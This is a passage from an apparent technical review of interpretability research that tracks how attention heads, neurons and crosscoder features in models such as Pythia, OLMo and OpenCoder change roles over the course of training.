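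Many of the final function vector heads had scored about as high on induction earlier in training as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell gradually while their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, since the final induction heads had low function vector scores throughout training.

The heads were selected by their final scores and traced backwards through training. The results therefore show that many function vector heads used to be induction heads, but not how many early induction heads later became function vector heads. A head that was strong on induction at step 1,000 and then became an attention sink would not be in either group. The same goes for a head that gained a high function vector score midway through training and then lost it.

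Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear, long before function vector heads do. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suggest that induction heads contributed to the first gains and function vector heads to the later ones. Ablating both groups at early checkpoints would test this.

Induction heads do not change roles in every model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the induction heads of a 14-million-parameter model kept their copying behaviour throughout training, even when the researchers altered the training data to strengthen or weaken it. Function vector scores are low in Pythia 70M, so this smaller model may be too small to have function vector heads.

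### Two explanations

Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this account, the model first learns to copy, then develops a more effective way to use examples in some of the same heads, and copying fades. This fits the findings that induction scores rise before function vector scores and that no function vector heads turn into induction heads. It does not explain why some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

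Their second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention serves several purposes, even though it still performs induction. Yin and Steinhardt point out that removing function vector heads without high induction scores still harms few-shot learning, which is difficult for this conjecture to explain. If function vector heads depended on induction, removing the ones without high induction scores should do less harm.

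This objection is weaker than it seems because the ablation spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 20 heads, and a head at the 92nd percentile ranks about 80th. The ablated heads could therefore include many with some induction behaviour, although a head ranked 80th may show very little.

The induction test is better evidence against the second conjecture, because its random tokens contain no few-shot task. A head that had only gained a second function for few-shot prompts could have kept its old attention pattern on random tokens, but the scores on those tokens fell. The heads' response to repetition must therefore have changed, through a change either in the heads or in the input they receive.

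### Training with less pressure to copy

To test the first conjecture, Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training and observing whether function vector heads still develop. The closest experiment so far is by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, who changed the loss so that copying would be less useful. They left out every position where the token and the one before it form a pair that has already occurred in the text:

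$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In the sequence A B C A B, the second B is in $\mathcal{M}$ because B has already followed A. The model still receives this token as input, but its prediction there does not affect training.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models with Pythia's design for 19,900 steps, one with the ordinary loss and one with the changed loss, which left out 31.7% of tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point, compared with one in the changed-loss model. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the changed-loss model. A third model, whose loss left out the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss did not cause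 the drop.

Function vector heads formed anyway, and removing them still harmed few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, average accuracy was 19.5% with the changed loss and 20.6% with the ordinary one. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, so that it could not be copied, accuracy was 22.1% with the changed loss and 15.1% with the ordinary one. Under this stricter test, both models began to improve at about the same time.

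These results count against the idea that a model needs strong induction heads before it can develop function vector heads. But the changed loss weakened induction without eliminating it. Some heads still attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, even though six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered that token's logit instead of raising it. So the attention pattern might still help function vector heads form, even if copying does not. The runs also ended soon after step 16,000, too early to show whether the function vector heads would become as strong as those in a fully trained Pythia model.

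### Roles in factual recall

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed more role changes in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", covering 160 facts of ten types, and chose facts that the finished model performed well on. They compared 40 checkpoints, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, with the finished model, which had trained on about 2.7 trillion.

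For each predicted token, they worked backwards through the network and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. A head is active at position $t$ if it belongs to the resulting circuit, in which case $c_t$ is 1, and otherwise 0. Its activity over a set of positions $T$ is

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} c_t$$

A head qualifies for a role if its average activity on the relevant tokens is above 0.1. If it qualifies for several roles, it gets the broadest one, which is the first in this table.

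| Role | Relevant tokens | Heads early in training | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | Answer to a single fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | | 113 | 423 |

(The numbers for entity heads are what remains after subtracting the other roles from the totals.)

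The share of heads that were active rose from 11% to 41%. Most of the early active heads were general, but by the end 45% of active heads had one of the three narrower roles. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on heads with broad functions and later adds specialised ones. Heads changed roles most often in the early and late layers, and less often in layers 10 to 18. The model took longer to learn facts about people, such as who directed a film, than facts about places, and learning them involved more role changes in those middle layers.

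The narrowest roles depend on very little evidence. The dataset has 12 facts about which sport an athlete plays. Suppose each answer is one token and a head is active on only one answer. Its average activity over the 12 answers is 0.08, too low for the relation-answer role, but its activity on that answer is 1, so it counts as answer-specific. If it becomes active on a second sports answer, the average rises to 0.17 and it becomes a relation-answer head. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overall trends hold for other reasonable thresholds, but small fluctuations could still change the roles of individual heads.

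### Turnover among answer-specific heads

The set of answer-specific heads changed more than any other. Its overlap between the finished model and the previous checkpoint was only 0.2, which Hakimi and colleagues stress as a sign of frequent role changes. But that checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens, so the comparison covers about 1.9 trillion tokens, more than two-thirds of training. It shows that many of these heads changed over a long period, not that they changed quickly.

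An overlap of 0.2 also means that the set keeps some of its heads. If both sets had 99 heads, they would share 33, compared with about 10 for two random sets of that size. OLMo-7B has public checkpoints every 1,000 steps in this part of training, so researchers could measure how fast the set changes.

### Why specialised heads increase while some become general

Hakimi and colleagues also calculated how often heads move from one role to another between checkpoints. If $N(\alpha \to \beta)$ is the number of moves from role $\alpha$ to role $\beta$, the transition probability is

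$$P(\alpha \to \beta) = \frac{N(\alpha \to \beta)}{\sum_{\gamma} N(\alpha \to \gamma)}$$

where the sum includes heads that keep their role or become inactive. Specialised heads tended to move towards more general roles. Inactive heads often became specialised, usually answer-specific, and many later became inactive again. General heads mostly stayed general or became relation-answer heads.

Although specialised heads tended to turn into general ones, their number grew because new specialised heads appeared faster than existing ones left. As an invented example, suppose that between two checkpoints 3% of 800 inactive heads become specialised and 25% of 60 specialised heads become general. Then 24 heads join the specialised group and 15 leave, so it grows by 9, even though a specialised head is much more likely to change than an inactive one.

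The rule for assigning roles can also overstate the change when a head moves from specialised to general. A head that stays active on the same answers but becomes active on enough other tokens counts as general, though it may have gained new uses without losing its original one.

The feed-forward layers changed roles less than the heads did. Most were general throughout, although many became relation-answer layers at around 150 to 170 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%. Those from the middle of the network onwards hardly changed roles. But the comparison with heads is uneven, because OLMo-7B has only 32 feed-forward layers, each containing thousands of neurons, and a large unit is more likely to be active on many kinds of token. Hakimi and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.9 for these layers and 0.1 for heads. Individual neurons could change roles within a layer that appears stable.

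### Retrieval heads that appear late

Some heads seem to specialise long after induction heads have formed. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy a requested piece of information from far back in a long text. In each test, the model had to recall a random five-character passphrase hidden in text from old books. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of tests, it attended most strongly to the passphrase sentence when the model had to answer.

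Bayram applied this test to 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B between 84 billion and 3.859 trillion tokens. The model had about 100 retrieval heads until about 2 trillion tokens. The number then rose abruptly and stayed mostly between 300 and 449. A study that stopped at 1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as in Pythia's training run, would have missed this increase.

The meaning of the increase is less clear. At around 2.9 trillion tokens, one checkpoint had only 112 retrieval heads, while neighbouring checkpoints had 300 to 400. The finished model had 87 by a similar test. Either most of the new heads lost the pattern in the last stage of training, or the test gives unstable counts, perhaps because many heads are close to the threshold.

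In the finished model, removing all 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy at finding the passphrase from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. This does not show that the several hundred heads at the late checkpoints all contributed to retrieval. The counts also do not show what the new heads did before they passed the test, and they come from a single training run, so another run might not show the same jump.

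### Heads that help with ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They followed two models closely, Pythia 410M and a 14-million-parameter addition to the Pythia suite.

The study measured how well a model distinguishes meanings by comparing its internal vectors for the same ambiguous word in pairs of sentences. People had rated how related the two meanings in each pair were. By the end of training, the distance between the vectors explained 15% of the variation in these ratings for the smallest model and 52% for Pythia 410M. Both models improved markedly between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and some heads began attending to the disambiguating word at about the same time.

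The disambiguating word always came just before the noun, so these could simply be previous-token heads. To check, Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, head (3,2) then attended mainly to "of", but head (3,1) still attended to "friendly". Neither head reliably attended to the disambiguating word when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". In Pythia 410M, several heads passed both tests. The same attention pattern in ordinary sentences can therefore come from either a simple positional rule or something closer to disambiguation.

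Rivière and Trott also disabled heads at each checkpoint by setting each head's query and key weights to zero, so that its attention no longer depended on the words. In the small model, disabling (3,1) harmed performance more early in training, while disabling (3,2) harmed it more later. The function stayed in the same layer, but the head that mattered most changed, which they call "passing the baton".

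In Pythia 410M, disabling the six most promising heads had a very small effect on average and no clear effect on the layer that distinguished meanings best. Many heads in this model may do overlapping work. The timing was similar in nine more versions of the small model trained from different random starting points, but the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half of them and layer 4 in the rest.

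### Adding layers during training

In all these studies, both the heads and their inputs change between checkpoints, so a changed score could be due to either. Models that gain layers during training help to separate the two causes. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, started with a four-layer model and repeatedly copied four of its layers until it had 36. For example, an eight-layer model with layers 0 to 7 became

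$$0,1,2,3,4,5,2,3,4,5,6,7$$

where the numbers show which layer each set of weights came from. After each step the copies trained independently.

Kapl and colleagues measured induction scores immediately before and after adding layers. The average score of the strongest heads fell after the early additions and recovered quickly with further training. The heads' weights had not changed when the score fell, but the copied layers had altered the input to later heads, so those heads attended differently.

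The induction heads that formed early also multiplied. The researchers traced the 12 strongest induction heads in the final model back to four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the 12 descended from two heads that already had high scores before the first copying step. One of those two still had a high score in its original position in the final model, but three of its copies scored higher. Function vector heads again emerged later, and six of the 12 strongest descended from two original heads.

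Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on this grown model and on a standard model that had 36 layers from the start. In both, few-shot learning depended more on function vector heads than on induction heads. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown model lost more few-shot ability than the standard one. They trained only one model of each kind at this size, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

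In the character-labelling task where in-context learning fades, a network grown from four layers to 12 also retained more in-context learning than one that had 12 layers throughout. The grown network's accuracy was similar to that of a network that stayed at four layers, so the advantage may come from starting small more than from copying heads.

### Changed roles and added ones

A head has changed roles if it stops contributing to its old task and starts contributing to a new one. A fall in the score for its old role is not enough to show this. In Xu's study, one former induction head in OLMoE had lost its induction pattern completely, yet ablating it still harmed induction. To show that a head has dropped its old role, researchers need to measure how ablating it affects the old task before and after its score falls.

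A new role is also hard to establish from scores alone. The function vector score measures the effect of a head's output on the answer, so it can rise because later layers have learned to use that output, even if the head has not changed. Something similar happened in Singh and colleagues' small network, where second-layer heads became part of a new strategy because the first layer had changed.

The evidence suggests that the function vector heads in Pythia switched roles rather than simply adding one, because their attention to repeated tokens weakened as their function vector scores rose. But the switch may be incomplete, since most models' function vector heads still rank fairly high on induction. Researchers could test this by removing the former induction heads at step 1,000 and again at the end of training, and measuring how well the model continues repeated sequences each time. They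 could also test whether the heads themselves had changed by putting the heads' weights from step 1,000 into the finished model. If the function vector scores stayed high, most of the change would be in the rest of the network.

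## Public checkpoints: neurons and features over training

A neuron can become more important to a model even though its behaviour has hardly changed. This happens to a neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to German text. Researchers can measure what a neuron responds to separately from how much the model depends on it, and the two often change at different times.

### A neuron that detects German

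Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed neuron 669 in layer 3. At each checkpoint they recorded its activations on European Parliament text, 10,000 in English and 10,000 in German, and fitted the threshold that best separated the languages. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of German samples the neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A neuron that flags 95 of 100 German samples and 5 English ones has an F1 of 0.95.

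They measured how much the model relied on the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text and recording how much the loss on German text rose. The F1 score had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Yet ablating the neuron this way raised the loss by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. If the numbers count Pythia's 154 checkpoints from zero, checkpoint 13 is step 3,000, checkpoint 20 is step 10,000 and checkpoint 100 is step 90,000.

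At around checkpoint 10, the model learned to detect German and, separately, to complete common German trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. Quirke and colleagues tested 189 trigrams, and the model learned almost all of them at this point, while the learning rate was warming up. Before checkpoint 30, ablating the German neuron made almost no difference to these predictions. Over the rest of training, the predictions gradually came to depend on the neuron, until ablating it more than doubled the loss on the trigrams.

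Late-layer neurons that continued the trigrams had come to activate only when the German neuron was active. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because it joins components that already existed. To confirm that the effect passed through later layers, they ablated the German neuron while holding those layers at their normal activations. This isolated the neuron's direct effect of raising the logits of common German words, which did not account for the loss on the trigrams.

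It is unclear why the circuit formed, since the trigram predictions hardly improved after the early transition. Quirke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it reduces false alarms. A neuron that recognises a German trigram may also respond weakly to unrelated English text, and requiring a German signal would prevent this. They chose trigrams that depended strongly on the German neuron, so the results show how this dependence developed but not how common it is.

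In total, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint, but most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15. For most of the 229, ablation had no noticeable effect on the loss. However, the ablations covered only every tenth checkpoint, so at most one tested checkpoint fell within the short period when the short-lived neurons detected German.

Neuron 669 is direct evidence that a neuron can gain influence while keeping its role. A neuron changes its role when it starts responding to something new, and a feature moves when the model represents the same property with different neurons. A growing ablation effect alone can't distinguish these cases, because a neuron may also matter more after taking on a second role. The F1 scores help because they show that neuron 669 already detected German before the model relied on it.

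### Fewer neurons carry subject-verb agreement

Tigges and colleagues treated each feed-forward layer as one unit when they studied subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons in Pythia 1B and in ten versions of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. They used pairs of prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one after both prompts.

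At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B scored 99.0% and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. Accuracy then fell slightly, ending training at 94.8% for Pythia 1B and a median of 91.7% for the smaller models.

To find the neurons responsible, Yao and colleagues gave each neuron $n$ a score at the position of the subject:

$$\text{RelP}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_n\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right], \qquad m = \log\frac{p(\text{right verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})}$$

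Here $v_n$ is the neuron's activation. The gradient estimates how much a small change in that activation would favour the right verb. Yao and colleagues calculated the gradient on a simplified copy of the model whose nonlinear parts stay fixed at their values for the current prompt. This makes the estimate less noisy.

The score only suggests which neurons matter, so they tested the highest-ranked ones by intervention. Let $G$ be the average of $m$ on the original prompts, and $G_{\text{other}}$ the same quantity when the subject has the opposite number. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages gives $G_{\text{avg}}$, and replacing them with their activations from the opposite prompt gives $G_{\text{swap}}$. Then

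$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G-G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose $G$ is 4 and $G_{\text{other}}$ is −4. If averaging the neurons lowers the gap to 1.6 and swapping them lowers it to −0.4, their necessity is 60% and their sufficiency is 55%. $k_{50}$ is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reaches 50% on both measures. The researchers tested neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the values of $k_{50}$ are estimates.

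| Training step, Pythia 1B | $k_{50}$ | Neurons also in the previous set |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 |

As the set shrank, it gained few new neurons. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been in the previous set, and 18 of them were still there at the end. Jaccard overlap would obscure this continuity, since it is only 0.12 between steps 2,000 and 5,000 even though 84% of the smaller set came from the larger one. The model's preference for the correct verb stayed about the same strength, so each remaining neuron had more influence on average.

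Despite the overall decline, the count doubled between steps 18,000 and 50,000, and with a stricter threshold of 70% it rose again at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this late rise occurred because the model relied more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb. Because the count covers only the subject's position, it can rise or fall without a matching change in the whole circuit.

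For the finished model they also assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, choosing some of the neurons by hand. Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position and respond to plurals. The other eight act at the position where the model predicts the verb, and some promote the correct verb while others suppress it. The circuit's necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83%. These scores are close to the 83% and 88% obtained with the same head and all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, which is about 6,000 times as many neurons.

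The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more than the neurons did. Head 7 in layer 15 was the most important at step 2,000, but by the end it had little effect and head 7 in layer 13 had replaced it. Path patching showed that neurons in earlier layers first acted through the layer-15 head, then through both, and finally mostly through the layer-13 head. A neuron can therefore keep supporting the same task while its effect passes through a different head.

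Eight of the ten smaller models broadly followed the same pattern. The other two had sudden spikes in training loss. In one, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 in the final set, yet the model's ability to handle agreement had not suffered. In the other, only one of 35 neurons remained, and the model had to relearn much of the ability. The first run suggests that a function can move to other neurons without a lasting loss of performance, at least after a disruption. But a neuron just below the cut-off may still contribute, so the old neurons may not have stopped working.

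### A small group with a large effect on rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons in the last feed-forward layer that strongly affect the prediction of rare tokens. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss:

$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{neuron } i \text{ fixed}}\right|$$

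Taking the absolute value means that a neuron counts as influential whether it helps or hurts the predictions. When they ranked the neurons by influence and plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales, the curve had three parts. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons formed a plateau of high influence. About 11% followed a power law,

$$\log \Delta\text{loss} \approx -\kappa \log(\text{rank}) + \beta$$

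and the influence of the remaining 87.4% fell away much faster. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, for example, the neuron ranked 40th would have half the influence of the one ranked 10th. The plateau consists of neurons that lie above this line.

Early in training there was almost no plateau, because the power law also described the top neurons. These neurons then gradually rose above the power law, and the gap was largest late in training. Liu and colleagues call the three parts phases and suggest a phase transition between the power law and the rapid decline, but this boundary is between neurons of different rank at one checkpoint rather than an abrupt change over time.

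Liu, Wang and Li (2025) used a stricter definition of rare tokens in a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization*. In several Pythia and GPT-2 models, they found a plateau of about 1% of neurons for rare tokens but none for common tokens. The plateau neurons tended to activate together, but they did not form a separate module, and the models did not use dedicated attention heads to reach them.

The influence curve describes the layer as a whole and does not track individual neurons. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons again at each checkpoint, so the plateau could keep its shape even if the neurons in it changed. Comparing the plateau's neurons across checkpoints would show whether the same neurons gained influence or others replaced them.

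### Changes that averages over experts hide

Hakimi and colleagues found that whole feed-forward layers in OLMo-7B mostly kept their roles, but stability in a large unit can hide change within it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural large unit is an expert, one of the feed-forward blocks among which a router distributes the tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared changes in experts with changes in the neurons inside them. They defined the importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ as

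$$I_i^e = \left\lVert w_i^e\right\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p$ is the weight the router gives the expert, and $w$ is the vector that the neuron contributes to the output. An expert's importance is the sum over its neurons. If one neuron's importance falls from 5 to 1 while another's rises from 1 to 5, the expert's total stays at 6.

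The researchers ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance and calculated the correlation between the rankings at two checkpoints. They did the same for experts. OLMoE has checkpoints from both pre-training, in which it learned to predict ordinary text, and post-training, which adapted it to instructions and human preferences. The researchers also used checkpoints from OpenMoE's pre-training and Instella's post-training.

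| Checkpoints compared | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighbouring pre-training checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE, neighbouring pre-training checkpoints | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, first step of post-training | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Instella, first step of post-training | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Both models, later post-training | above 0.997 | above 0.997 |

Small changes added up during pre-training. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlation for neurons was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE.

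Adding up many neurons also averages out random variation, so some of the difference between experts and neurons is expected. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked whether the changes recurred on separate text. Among the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE, 89% of neurons changed in the same direction on both sets of text, compared with 71% among all changes. They also looked at intervals in which the router moved at most 5% of its load between experts but the neuron rankings changed considerably. Of 240 such intervals in OLMoE, 209 met both conditions again on the separate text, and in all 209 most of the change was within experts.

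Post-training changed the neuron-importance rankings far less than pre-training overall. In Instella, however, the first step of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, changed them about as much as a typical interval between OpenMoE's pre-training checkpoints. The correlations do not give a rate of change, because the amount of training between checkpoints varies. The measure reflects the size of a neuron's contribution rather than its effect on the answer, so a neuron may move up the ranking without gaining a new role.

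### Why one neuron can carry several features

A model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that combines several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes it as compressing many features into a limited number of dimensions.

For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions are

$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

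The first neuron's value then depends on all three features, so that value alone isn't enough to tell which one is present. To read a feature, a later layer can measure how far the pair of values points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the result is 1 in its own direction and −0.5 in each of the others, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. This works well if features are rarely active at the same time, because two active features would interfere with each other.

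A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to recover such directions. It learns a long list of possible features and reconstructs a model's activations using only a few of them at a time. But autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different lists, so feature 20 in one need not correspond to feature 20 in another. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) point out in *TopK Language Models* that even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features if their random starting points differ.

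A crosscoder avoids the need to match lists by learning one list for all the checkpoints. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint $c$ and collect its activations $x_c$. An encoder combines them into a single set of feature strengths $f$, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs that checkpoint's activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c$$

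ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x_c-\hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^c\rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Each feature keeps the same index $i$ across checkpoints but has a separate decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^c$ for each checkpoint $c$. If this vector is close to zero at one checkpoint, the model hardly represents the feature there.

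### Features that persist, fade or appear

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders with 16,384 features to the output of the middle layer in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. For Pythia, they focused on checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement in BLiMP rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same.

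They wanted to know which features affected the model's answers at each checkpoint. A feature's indirect effect is the change in

$$\log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

when researchers set the feature to zero. To save compute, Bayazit and colleagues estimated this from gradients. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint $c$ is then

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

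If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the RelIE values are the same. Effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would also give those values, so RelIE shows when a feature mattered most but not how much. It also ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that once helped and later did equal harm would look stable.

The researchers labelled the most important features by reading the text that activated them most. These are some examples from Pythia:

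| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
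| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word endings faded, and features for grammatical categories became more important. Many of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, and some mattered at all three checkpoints. Others were specific to one checkpoint, even though accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens. A smaller group mattered at 1 and 286 billion but not at 4 billion, and most of these were hard to interpret. OLMo showed a similar shift towards grammatical categories in training up to 3 trillion tokens.

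Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a move from specific to more abstract features. The evidence shows more abstract features replacing specific ones, not a single feature becoming more abstract. In a crosscoder, each feature has one activation strength for a given piece of text, shared by all checkpoints, so a feature for "-ans" can't turn into a feature for plural nouns. If a direction in the model changed meaning like this, the crosscoder would probably split it into two features, one fading and one growing.

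The multilingual model BLOOM developed more features that worked across languages during training. At 6 billion tokens, it had separate features for some grammatical categories in different languages. By 341 billion, the most important features for agreement overlapped more, especially between languages that use the Latin alphabet. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets, which are not evidence of shared grammar.

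Some features may look more specific to one checkpoint than they are. Bayazit and colleagues used the usual kind of penalty on feature strength, which can make shared features appear to belong to one model. To avoid this effect, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch. RelIE does not remove the problem, because a feature whose decoder vector has wrongly shrunk to zero at a checkpoint has no measured effect there. The labels also depend on human judgement. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how models forget earlier tasks, warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth.

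The crosscoders also do not show which neurons produce a feature. They use the output of a whole layer, which combines contributions from many heads and neurons. A feature could keep the same direction in that output even as the neurons producing it changed during training.

### Other ways to keep track of a feature

He and colleagues applied a similar idea to the readout matrix of Pythia 160M. A dictionary trained across checkpoints could reconstruct both early and late versions of the matrix with one numbered list of features. An autoencoder trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones. Autoencoders trained separately for each checkpoint needed many more active features and did not share a numbering. However, the shared list required a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint.

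Takahashi and colleagues instead built sparsity into the language model itself. In all but the last two layers, they kept only the 64 largest values in each token's vector and set the rest to zero, phasing this in over the first fifth of training. Because the vector's dimensions stay the same throughout training, researchers can follow a single dimension without fitting an autoencoder.

In a 24-layer model, dimension 894 came to respond selectively to the word "work". It did this only in the lower layers for the first 1,000 steps or so, and later in almost every layer. The higher layers may partly have inherited this response through the residual stream. Increasing the dimension's value in layer 22 also made the model write more about work.

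This design makes features easier to follow but changes the model under study. In one comparison of 24-layer models, the sparse model correctly answered 31% of an easy set of science questions, while an ordinary model answered 56%. The sparse model's features may also develop differently, because an ordinary model can spread information over all its dimensions.

### When a function moves to other neurons

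*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a function moves between neurons during normal training. It followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", across 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B. The checkpoints ranged from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate.

For each element, Wilam compared every neuron's activation when the word had its Python role with its activation when the same word did not. The 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest difference formed the element's carrier set. To measure noise, Wilam repeated the procedure with a second set of prompts at the same checkpoint. On average, the two carrier sets shared 84% of their members, so a difference of 16% could arise without any change in the model.

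For 16 of the elements, Python's grammar largely determines some later token, such as the colon at the end of a "for" line. The loss on these tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the model's dependence on the current carriers kept growing. At 4 billion tokens, removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training.

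However, none of the 169 carrier sets settled on fixed members. Late in training, about 30% of a set changed within 20,000 to 30,000 steps, beyond the 16% due to noise. The test detected at least 99% of the abrupt artificial settling points that Wilam inserted into the data, so it would probably have found a real one.

Wilam then removed from the finished model the neurons that had been identified as carriers at 84 billion tokens. Only 14% of them were still in the current carrier sets. Removing these old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, which was not a clear difference (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). This effect was 0.28 nats smaller than that of removing the current carriers, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. The function had therefore moved at least partly to other neurons while performance stayed the same.

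Of the neurons that dropped out of a set between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. This suggests that the function moves around within a larger pool of suitable neurons. No set as a whole returned to an earlier state.

These results contrast with those for the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B, where 18 of the 21 neurons at step 18,000 were still in the circuit at the end. Yao and colleagues selected a few neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Wilam selected thousands by their response to the text. A few influential neurons could persist within a much larger, changing set, but if that had happened in OpenCoder, removing the old carriers would probably have had a clearer effect.

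The learning rate may also matter, because it stayed constant in OpenCoder but declined in Pythia. In an additional OpenCoder run with a declining rate, change slowed in all 169 carrier sets. But the training data changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the slowdown.

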